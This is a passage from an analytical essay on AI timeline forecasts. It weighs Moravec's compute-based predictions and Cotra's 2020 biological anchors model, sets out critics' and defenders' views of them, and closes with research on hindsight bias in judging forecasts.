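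A reader who reread the book concluded that those forty years refer to computing power on a personal computer. Two pages later, Moravec describes the robot that will work alongside people "in half a century", which would be about 2038. Its reasoning would be "astonishingly better than a human's", but its perception and movement would be only about as good as ours. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) gives a still later date for human-level AI, roughly 2040. The headline of a 1995 Wired interview with Moravec, archived by Elon University, gives the same date.

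Yudkowsky's critics have the better reading of the 1988 sentence, because it is about hardware and begins with an "if". But Moravec had already made a forecast for 2010 in 1978, by a different argument, and that one failed. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), he observes that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, about as long to get from worms to simple vertebrates, and about as long again to get to humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. He predicted that the next thirty-year step would bring "truly smart machines by 2010".

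An even earlier essay was bolder. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that computers were about a million times too slow, thought the gap could be closed in ten years, and expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The main forecasts look like this:

| Written | Brain estimate (operations a second) | What Moravec expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
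| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, after an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| 1976 | 1 trillion | Human equivalence | "Perhaps by the next decade" |
| 1978 | 1 trillion | A $10 million computer as powerful as a brain | By the 21st century |
| 1978 | 1 trillion | Truly smart machines | 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million computer as powerful as a brain | Before 2010 |
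| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | The same power in cheap machines | 2020s |

Some of Moravec's early forecasts were conditional. He recalls that he first imagined an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars, then an effort like the nuclear weapons laboratories', and had given up on both by the mid-1980s. Still, people who call him right are usually thinking of his 1988 book, not his 1970s essays, in which he used much the same argument about hardware and hoped for human-level machines decades too early.

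### Did computing become cheap on schedule?

The supercomputer part of the 1988 forecast came true early. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2010. Moravec notes that robotics researchers could not use the supercomputers of the time, so the early hardware was not a test of his view that AI follows once AI researchers have enough compute.

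The $1,000 half is harder to judge. The two graphics cards used to train the winning image network of 2012 cost about $1,000 together when released in 2010, and could perform just over 3 trillion FLOP a second at full speed. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the price-performance of graphics chips had doubled roughly every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, $1,000 would have bought 10 trillion FLOP a second by about 2014 and 100 trillion by about 2022. By this estimate, the date in the 1988 forecast was about sixteen years too late, and the date in the 1998 forecast was about right.

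Moravec, however, was measuring general-purpose computers. If those stay 40 times slower than graphics chips, as they were in the work of Cireşan and colleagues, the two dates become roughly 2027 and 2036. The 1988 forecast then looks almost perfect, and the 1998 one somewhat optimistic. Counting general-purpose computers instead of graphics chips moves each date by about 13 years, which is further than a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move it.

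Graphics chips also made up for a slowdown that Moravec had not expected. In 1998 he wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. His graph showed "no sign of abatement" and, if anything, suggested that the doubling time would shrink further. Epoch AI's doubling time of two and a half years is much longer than 12 months, even though it is for the chips that suit AI best.

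Moravec could have foreseen the graphics chips, since Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, raised the general point in the peer commentary. Clemmensen noted that Moravec had assumed a general-purpose computer in his 1998 paper, and suggested that specialised or reprogrammable hardware might get there sooner. Moravec agreed that such hardware sometimes helps, and gave graphics hardware as an example, though not one from AI. He added that even there "the advantage may be fleeting".

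### Why a poor estimate can give a good date

When computing per dollar grows exponentially, a large error in a forecaster's estimate of the compute needed becomes a small error in the date. If computing per dollar doubles every T years and the estimate is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by T × log₂k. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is about 5 years if each doubling takes 18 months and about 8 years if it takes 30 months.

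| Error in the compute needed | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 7 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 13 years | 20 years | 33 years |

Five years is a small error for a forecast made forty years ahead. Moravec could have been wrong about the brain by a factor of ten in either direction and still have named a year between about 2025 and 2035. An accurate date is therefore poor evidence that he was right about the brain. Sandberg's estimates, however, range from 1 trillion to 10 quadrillion, and an error as large as that factor of 10,000 would noticeably change the date despite the trend.

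The forecaster's assumption about price works in the same way, and in Moravec's case it did more to set the date than the brain did. A $10 million computer costs 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 one. That is 13.3 doublings, or 20 years at 18 months each, which is the gap between his 2010 and his 2030. Similarly, going from the few billion dollars he hoped for in 1974 to a $1,000 machine is worth more than thirty years, while raising the brain estimate from 1 trillion to 10 trillion is worth only five. (Moravec's 2004 account gives the price in the 1988 forecast as $10,000, where the book has $1,000. That slip alone is worth another five years.)

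Errors in the trend itself are far more damaging. At 18 months per doubling, there are 28 doublings between 1988 and 2030. The same 28 would have ended in 2016 at 12 months each, in 2044 at 24 months, and in 2058 at 30 months. Moravec's simple model in the peer commentary is equally sensitive. It starts with a machine that runs 100 million instructions a second and assumes that human-level AI requires a millionfold improvement. If the cost of computing halves every year, AI arrives in year 20. If it halves every 30 months, AI arrives in year 50.

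So a forecaster like Moravec has to be roughly right about the trend, but can be wrong about nearly everything else. It therefore matters whether he had good reason to expect the trend to last, and he had some. He recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were near their limit, because their finest details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Progress then sped up, partly because research laboratories already had solutions that manufacturers could adopt when they needed them. When the same worries returned in 1996, he expected the same outcome for the same economic reason. That argument was a better basis for a forecast than extending a line on a graph.

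Moravec's candidates for the next technology did less well. He described quantum dots and single-electron transistors, which would work better as they shrank, as contenders to take over, but chipmakers have mainly kept improving the conventional transistor. This fits Muehlhauser's view that a capability is easier to forecast than the technical solution behind it.

### Right for the stated reasons

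The strongest evidence of Moravec's skill is that he said AI was short of compute when most of his field disagreed. His thesis adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. A typical computer then ran a million instructions a second, one ten-millionth of Moravec's 1988 estimate of the human brain's computing power. His slogan was "With enough power anything will fly," and in the 1976 essay he compared AI to early aviation, in which engineers without a powerful enough engine wasted their effort on refinements.

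By 1998 he also had evidence from thirty years of computer vision. A machine running 1 million instructions a second could follow a white line, one running 10 million could follow more complex patches of grey, and one running 100 million could follow a road. Similarly, programs that read printed text used hand-built feature detectors at 10 million instructions a second and began to learn unusual typefaces from examples past 100 million. Moravec correctly concluded that learning would matter more as computers got faster.

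The economist Robin Hanson found a weakness in this evidence. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because those fields seemed to be limited by computing power. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to be limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told about the world. If they were right, progress in Moravec's examples was weak evidence about the rest of AI. Hanson asked Moravec whether the link between hardware and progress would hold for gathering that knowledge.

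Moravec's answer was only partly convincing. He agreed that intelligence would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" and that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but he maintained that computer power determined the pace of progress at the time. He hoped that a large commercial robotics industry would gather the data. Hanson's bottleneck was real, and Moravec did not predict what removed it. Language models learned mostly from text that people had put on the internet for other reasons.

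### Right by accident

In a list of questions for Moravec, Gwern calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and asks how Moravec made it. GPT-5.5 Pro, an AI model from OpenAI, objected to the list and wrote a revised one, which Gwern published below the original. The revised list includes a question about "which part was accidentally right". It also suggests that Moravec mostly estimated the compute needed to run a mind, whereas AI companies use enormous amounts of compute to train one so that running it takes little. Moravec's own writings go a long way towards answering these questions.

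The point about training is mostly fair. His target of 10 or 100 trillion operations a second is the speed of a working brain, and it leaves out the compute needed to produce that brain's knowledge and skills. But he did consider training. In his 1998 paper, he imagined large computers at a factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one in a robot, which would learn from big sets of examples and pass the results on to every robot. If the robot's computer did 100 trillion operations a second, the factory computer would do about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. This was a good guess, but he didn't use it to work out his date.

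If AI had to be developed on a $1,000 computer, it would arrive later than Moravec predicted. A single computer at that price would need 1,000 years to do what the factory computer does in one. Waiting until $1,000 buys a machine as powerful as the factory computer would take ten more doublings of computing power per dollar, which is 15 years at the pace Moravec assumed in 1988 and 25 at the pace Epoch AI measured. That would put AI between 2045 and 2055.

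AI companies did not wait, because they were willing to spend far more than $1,000. Moravec had assumed they would not be. In 1998 the fastest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years. But he thought nobody would use them for AI, because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available at low cost. He overlooked the answer in his own remarks about the factory computer in the same paper. A trained program can be copied as often as its owner likes, which spreads the cost of training over all the copies.

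Moravec came closer in his replies to Hanson. He wrote that "Maybe Microsoft or someone else" would greatly increase its researchers' computing power, which would speed up the work "somewhat". He also worked through a case in which the field fires all but ten of its 1,000 researchers and gives each of the ten a supercomputer costing $10 million a year. The hardware is then good enough in year 14 instead of year 20, but Moravec thought ten people could not make enough discoveries in that time. Microsoft did later pay for much of OpenAI's computing, but Moravec had described this only as a possibility and did not change his forecast.

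His 2028 date therefore contains two large errors in opposite directions. He left out the cost of training, which should have made him expect AI later, and companies' willingness to pay for it, which should have made him expect AI earlier. His timing was lucky because these errors offset each other, though nobody can say exactly how well, because nobody knows the minimum compute that human-level AI needs. If he had corrected only the second error, he would have forecast AI for about 2010, and people would remember him as wrong.

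He also expected robots to come first. In the essay *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec described four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. He expected the first, with roughly the brainpower of a reptile, between 2000 and 2010, and *Rise of the Robots* predicts mobile robots as big as people by 2010. He thought robots would lead for commercial reasons. A program on an ordinary computer can leave the hard parts of a problem to its user, but a robot has to see and move for itself, so each improvement would earn money.

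Instead, software that reads and writes text came first. According to Huxiu, Moravec now spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT and says his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he expected of them in the 1980s. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person but are not close to human dexterity. When thousands of engineers at a recent robotics conference in China voted on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050, the vast majority said no.

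Moravec's other famous idea was a better guide to this than his forecast. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning is comparatively easy for computers, while perception and movement, which any one-year-old manages, are very hard. Someone who took the paradox seriously might have expected machines to do mathematics before they could clear a table. Page 70 of *Mind Children* similarly describes a robot that reasons far better than it moves.

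Moravec was wrong about the method. He thought that advanced AI would have specially designed modules, and that programmers would write in its abilities and motives. In the 1980s, Hinton was developing neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec thought they were a dead end. In 1998 he was still writing that "more situation-specialized" designs seemed much superior for robots. He told Kagan-Kans that he was astonished when Hinton's ideas produced a machine that could pass the Turing test. A real strength of his argument about compute is that it did not depend on any particular method, so this mistake did not undermine it.

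### Kurzweil, Legg and the counting of successes

Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, like Moravec, gave dates near 2030. Kurzweil has long forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Playboy's *Ray Kurzweil* (2016) gives 2045 as his date for the "Singularity", when computers will far outthink people. Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution in 2011 with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. All three men's forecasts may turn out well. GPT-4.5 has already passed a five-minute Turing test, though Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires much longer conversations.

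All three also rely on the same trend. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one consequence of a broader law that the pace of technology increases exponentially. He thought more than enough new computing technologies were in development to keep Moore's law going for a very long time. According to Huxiu, Moravec's work strongly influenced Kurzweil's well-known charts. Legg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) also uses the retina calculation as its lower bound for the compute that human-level AI needs.

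Suppose that in 2000 there was an even chance that computing would keep getting cheaper fast enough for the next thirty years, and that each of three forecasts had an 80% chance of coming true if it did and no chance if it didn't. Each forecast would then have a 40% chance overall. If the three were independent, they would all come true 6.4% of the time. If they shared only the trend, they would all come true 25.6% of the time. If they also shared the estimate of the brain and the graph, the figure would approach the 40% chance of a single forecast. Three successes would therefore be stronger evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than three independent successes.

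Legg probably adds the most to Moravec's forecast. He expected growth in data, as well as compute, to make better learning methods possible, which is closer to what happened than Moravec's predictions about robots. He also gave a probability distribution that people can score.

Kurzweil has made enough predictions for others to grade his record. He judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be right. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they rated about 42% of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 as true or weakly true. These grades cover many technologies besides AI, and the predictions are not independent, because most come from one book with one set of assumptions. Still, the grades suggest that knowing the trend in computing helped Kurzweil much less in predicting what people would do with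 computers than in predicting the computers themselves.

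## Why does the 2020 "biological anchors" forecast now look decades too late?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used an approach similar to Moravec's and arrived at a date of about 2050. She corrected both of the large errors in his date by counting the compute needed to train an AI system as well as to run it, and by assuming that companies would spend billions of dollars on training.

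Many forecasters now expect Moravec's 2028 to turn out closer than Cotra's date in the 2050s, which would mean that a careful model gave a worse date than a crude one. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, praised most of Cotra's assumptions but wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. By his account, the debate is now over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

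### How the model gets to 2050

Cotra wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that as a proxy she estimated when someone could afford the compute to train a single system that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

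Cotra started from the brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing about once a second. If a firing is worth one FLOP or a little more, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure. Cotra guessed that a transformative system built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much computation as the brain. The system could be somewhat less capable than a person, but human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, as cameras are less efficient than eyes.

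The harder problem was how much training such a system would need. Cotra used six guesses, her "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets them out:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much calculation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
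| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much calculation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. The effect of a change shows at once when a network is learning to predict the next word, but it might take months to show when a network is learning to run a company, so each change takes far more compute to evaluate.

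Cotra adjusted the anchors by judgement. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 32 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Using that figure directly for the lifetime anchor would have implied that transformative AI was likely with the systems of 2020, so Cotra set the anchor's median about 10,000 times higher. She told Filan that the model's estimates of the compute required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should still be very uncertain after reading the report.

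She then estimated when someone could afford that much compute. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Each year, a dollar would therefore buy about 1.3 times as much compute, companies would spend 1.4 times as much, and algorithms would be about 1.3 times as efficient, so effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold.

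Under these settings, half the weight lies below roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. In 2025, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 250 million. By 2042, effective compute has grown about 4 million-fold, and spending reaches its limit of around $400 billion for one training run. Growth then slows to 1.8-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 60 takes seven more years, and effective compute reaches the 10³⁵ FLOP mark in 2049.

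Cotra's full calculation treats the anchors as ranges and limits how far algorithms can improve. It gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The chance reaches 50% by 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned readers that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

### Threefold, not 1.3-fold

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's measurements with the growth rates in a later version of the model, published in 2023 by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. As Alexander presents the comparison, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of compute. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added a little more growth. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or threefold. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth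 in physical compute, a threefold improvement in algorithms means that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute, but this is probably a slip. It is the same number he gives for Epoch AI's measurement of physical compute, and it does not fit Cotra's date. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching 10³⁵ means crossing twelve orders of magnitude:

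| Annual growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Growth of 3.6-fold would have put Cotra's date in the early 2040s. Crox himself puts growth at about 2.5-fold in Davidson's model and about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data, so the forecasters underestimated growth by more than Alexander reports.

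Alexander is right, though, that the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress caused most of the error. In the hand calculation, if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 and nothing else changes, spending reaches its limit in about 2031 instead of 2042. But by 2049 companies are spending the same amount either way, so the forecast date does not move. Changing only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, moves the date to 2036. Changing both moves it to 2035.

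Cotra also forecast spending well. In 2022 a tournament put similar questions to superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $50 million on GPT-4 in 2022 and about $400 million on GPT-4.5, which came out in 2025. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was probably too high, but it was much closer than the superforecasters' median, and she made it two years earlier. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her model gives only about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' numbers. When asked directly for that probability, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%.

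### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained leading image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than the 2012 winner to reach that accuracy. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

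Cotra then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on transformative AI, because nobody had yet trained such a system to measure. The reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image network had become an easy task, and the methods for harder tasks were improving faster.

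With 1.7-fold progress, the hand calculation gives 2042, so about half the gap between 2049 and 2036 came from Cotra's own adjustment. The other half came from evidence she could hardly have had. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, mostly covered older kinds of software. Her colleague Paul Christiano summarised it as a halving every 13 to 36 months, which is at most 1.9-fold a year.

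A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure largely determined the answer in advance. The commenter argues that if Cotra had used a higher number for algorithms, she would have changed some other number to keep the date respectable. Alexander replies that she had little room to do this because only one good study was available. But the commenter points out that Cotra listed about five reasons when she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. She evidently had some room to adjust her forecast, but that doesn't show that she used it to please anyone, and it is hard to think of evidence that would.

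### The anchors mattered too

Alexander also reports that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. The new growth rates account for only about half of that change, though Alexander's report makes them look like the full explanation. Crox found that they moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He got to about 2030 by also cutting the compute required from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³².

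That cut came from estimates of what existing AI systems could do, not from biology. Davidson's introduction, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes a framework in which abilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds that Davidson used Cotra's method to set the final requirement, but let AI speed up AI research on the way there. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox could work forward from existing systems and ignore the brain.

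The choice of anchor affects the forecast more than Alexander suggests. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that the differences between the rest hardly matter across twelve orders of magnitude. But at Cotra's rate of growth, every factor of ten in the compute required adds two and a half years to the forecast. One forecaster who kept all her other numbers but chose a lower requirement got a median of about 2030. The hand calculation also gives 2030 with a requirement of 10³² FLOP and growth of 10.7-fold a year.

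The lower anchors may have deserved more weight. Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, and they still aren't human-level AI. He confuses the length of a task with the delay before feedback in training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with immediate feedback, and they can still work for hours. If anything, that suggests training with short horizons goes further than Cotra expected.

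Cotra's adjustment for human inefficiency also had weaker support than it appeared to. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that human designs were about 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the AI algorithms of 2020. A factor of 300 equals about six years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

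### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still uses the threefold figure and attributes the gain to new training techniques and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If physical compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year, or twelve orders of magnitude in nine years.

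Compute matters under either estimate, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence. It compares OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the length of the tasks its systems could complete, and finds that both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. Many things grew exponentially in those years, so the match is weak evidence that one caused the other. But if algorithmic progress does depend on compute, Cotra should not have treated the two as separate trends, because more spending on compute would also have produced better algorithms.

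A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* blames a different omission, arguing that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the help AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. When Davidson included that help, the date moved about ten years earlier. In February 2026, Alexander thought this effect had barely begun, so it could not explain an error that was already visible.

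### Yudkowsky's faster route

In a long 2021 essay, Yudkowsky attacked the report and called forecasting from biology a trick that never works. He argued that a compute estimate is meaningful only for a particular method, and that nobody knew which method would produce human-level AI. He also found the report's answer of thirty years suspicious, because people have for decades been predicting AI in about thirty years. He expected AI sooner, but gave few numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions one, a not entirely serious offer of even odds on 2030.

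Yudkowsky's complaint about thirty years is weak. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, noted that his own median forecast was forty years away and that several people who had used the same analysis had medians of fifteen years or less.

One of Yudkowsky's technical guesses also looks weaker now. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the usual way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Systems descended from that design have since gone far past that level. Developers have changed the design and the training, so they have not tested his exact guess, but Karnofsky's view that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender looks better today.

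Yudkowsky did better on the date. As Alexander reconstructs it, his argument was that either deep learning would reach human-level AI quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. The 2021 essay supports this reading. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning might still be the leading method at the end, but only if the end came before 2030. He also wrote that if human-level AI came as early as 2025, it might come by a route that some researchers already knew.

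But he thought deep learning was the less likely of the two to succeed quickly. If AI arrives by 2030 through larger and better-trained neural networks, he will have been right to expect it early but largely wrong about why. He would deserve credit for leaving that possibility open, though some of his success would be luck in timing.

People disagree about whether reasoning models are the new paradigm. Since 2024, companies have trained language models with rewards for correct answers, so that the models work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander sees this as a change of pace but not a new paradigm. According to a 2026 reply to him, it is exactly the sort of thing Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up.

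Alexander has the better case on the word "paradigm". Reasoning models are still large neural networks trained mostly on text, and they need more compute than their predecessors to answer a question. Running a model for longer on a question can soon cost more than hiring a person. But the reply is right that training compute, which Cotra measured, now predicts ability less well on its own.

The two sides may disagree mainly about the label. Anyone can call a new training method "algorithmic progress" once it works and add it to the multiplier, and then Cotra's framework fits whatever happened. The framework deserves credit only if the improvement follows from a rate that someone could have estimated beforehand. The studies available in 2020 estimated at most a 1.9-fold improvement a year.

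### The other critics, and Karnofsky's defence

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast, for all its detail, depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks this criticism was misplaced, since AI may well arrive before Moore's law ends. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. This was a good criticism that didn't require hindsight. But it was a reason to think AI could arrive either earlier or later than forecast, and Nostalgebraist did not say that 2050 was too late.

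Of all the critics, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to identifying both the mistake and a way to guard against it. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for entering the key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. If Cotra had given equal weight to 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and threefold progress, the middle date in the hand calculation would have been 2042, and early dates would have received much more than 8%.

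Karnofsky defended the report by reading it as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date, because by the time someone can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. Transformative AI in 2030 would then be consistent with the model. Cotra had already made the same argument in the report. But she also thought that other obstacles might cause delay, and on balance she treated the dates as a rough central estimate.

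His own median forecast of about 2060 does not fit his defence, because it should have been earlier than 2050 if that year was a soft upper bound. He said he tended to adjust towards later dates because the burden of proof lay on anyone who predicted such a large change. His summary for general readers, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also lists the method's many uncertain assumptions as a weakness. Uncertain assumptions are a good reason to widen the range of dates, but not to move it later.

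How much the late median mattered depends on how people used it. Cotra told Filan that the important question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more, and the report supported that estimate. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that the thirty-year median steered funding anyway. The participant who blamed the missing help from AI, and who had worked at a research group funded by Open Philanthropy, doubts that it did, at least for technical research. People mostly preferred to plan for early dates, because they had more chance of making a difference if AI came soon.

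The 2026 reply to Alexander dismisses all of these defences. It argues that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Yudkowsky's was much better than Cotra's. It also objects to the evolution anchor, which assumes that the average ancestor's nervous system did about as much calculation as a nematode worm's. The reply argues that this is so irrelevant to human intelligence that it casts doubt on every other estimate in Cotra's report.

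The objection to the worms is fair, but it makes little difference, because removing the evolution and lifetime anchors hardly moves the median of the weights. These forecasts can't yet be judged by their outcomes because there is no outcome, and even if there were, Yudkowsky gave too few probabilities for anyone to score him properly. Cotra published numbers that anyone can check, and later came third in a 2025 survey of AI forecasts.

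### What would still count for or against it

No economy is doubling every two and a half years, so by Cotra's definition transformative AI has not arrived. If it arrives before 2030, she will have given that about an 8% chance, for a Brier score of 0.85. A rival who said 50% would get a better score, 0.25, having given the outcome about six times the probability she did. If 2040 passes without transformative AI, her forecast will look reasonable again, and the claim that it was decades too late will be harder to defend.

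The anchors allow some earlier tests. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2026, a system trained in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP has the effective compute of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, or about 5 × 10³⁰ if they became six times as efficient each year. At either rate, AI has passed the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy, and on recent trends it will reach the short-horizon anchor between about 2027 and 2030. Cotra set the requirement too high if systems of that size can do most of the work that people do at a computer, but the higher anchors gain support if they plainly can't.

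Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, but she modelled when someone could train a system capable of causing that growth. Regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of robots could separate the two by years. People may then disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived, with critics of the forecast dating it to the first capable system and defenders waiting for the growth figures.

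Even the arrival of transformative AI in 2050 would not fully vindicate Cotra's model. Algorithms have already improved much faster than she assumed, so her date can be right only if AI requires much more compute than she thought, growth slows sharply, or something other than compute holds AI back. Her errors would then have cancelled out, as Moravec's may have.

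## How are forecasters' records retold once the outcome is known?

Critics who now say that Cotra should have expected faster algorithmic progress know how fast it turned out to be, which she could not have known in 2020. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement.

### What people think they would have known

In the founding experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event few of them would know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students assigned probabilities to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence stating which outcome had happened.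 There were four versions of that sentence, three of them false.

Students who had read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had also read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the probability rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled its odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. At that rate, if people in 2020 would have given an AI milestone a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4), people who know it happened would think it had a 33% chance (1 to 2).

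Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won rated the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 for relevance on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Readers of old AI forecasts are in a similar position. Nostalgebraist's passing remark about Cotra's source for algorithmic progress stands out today partly because we know the error was there.

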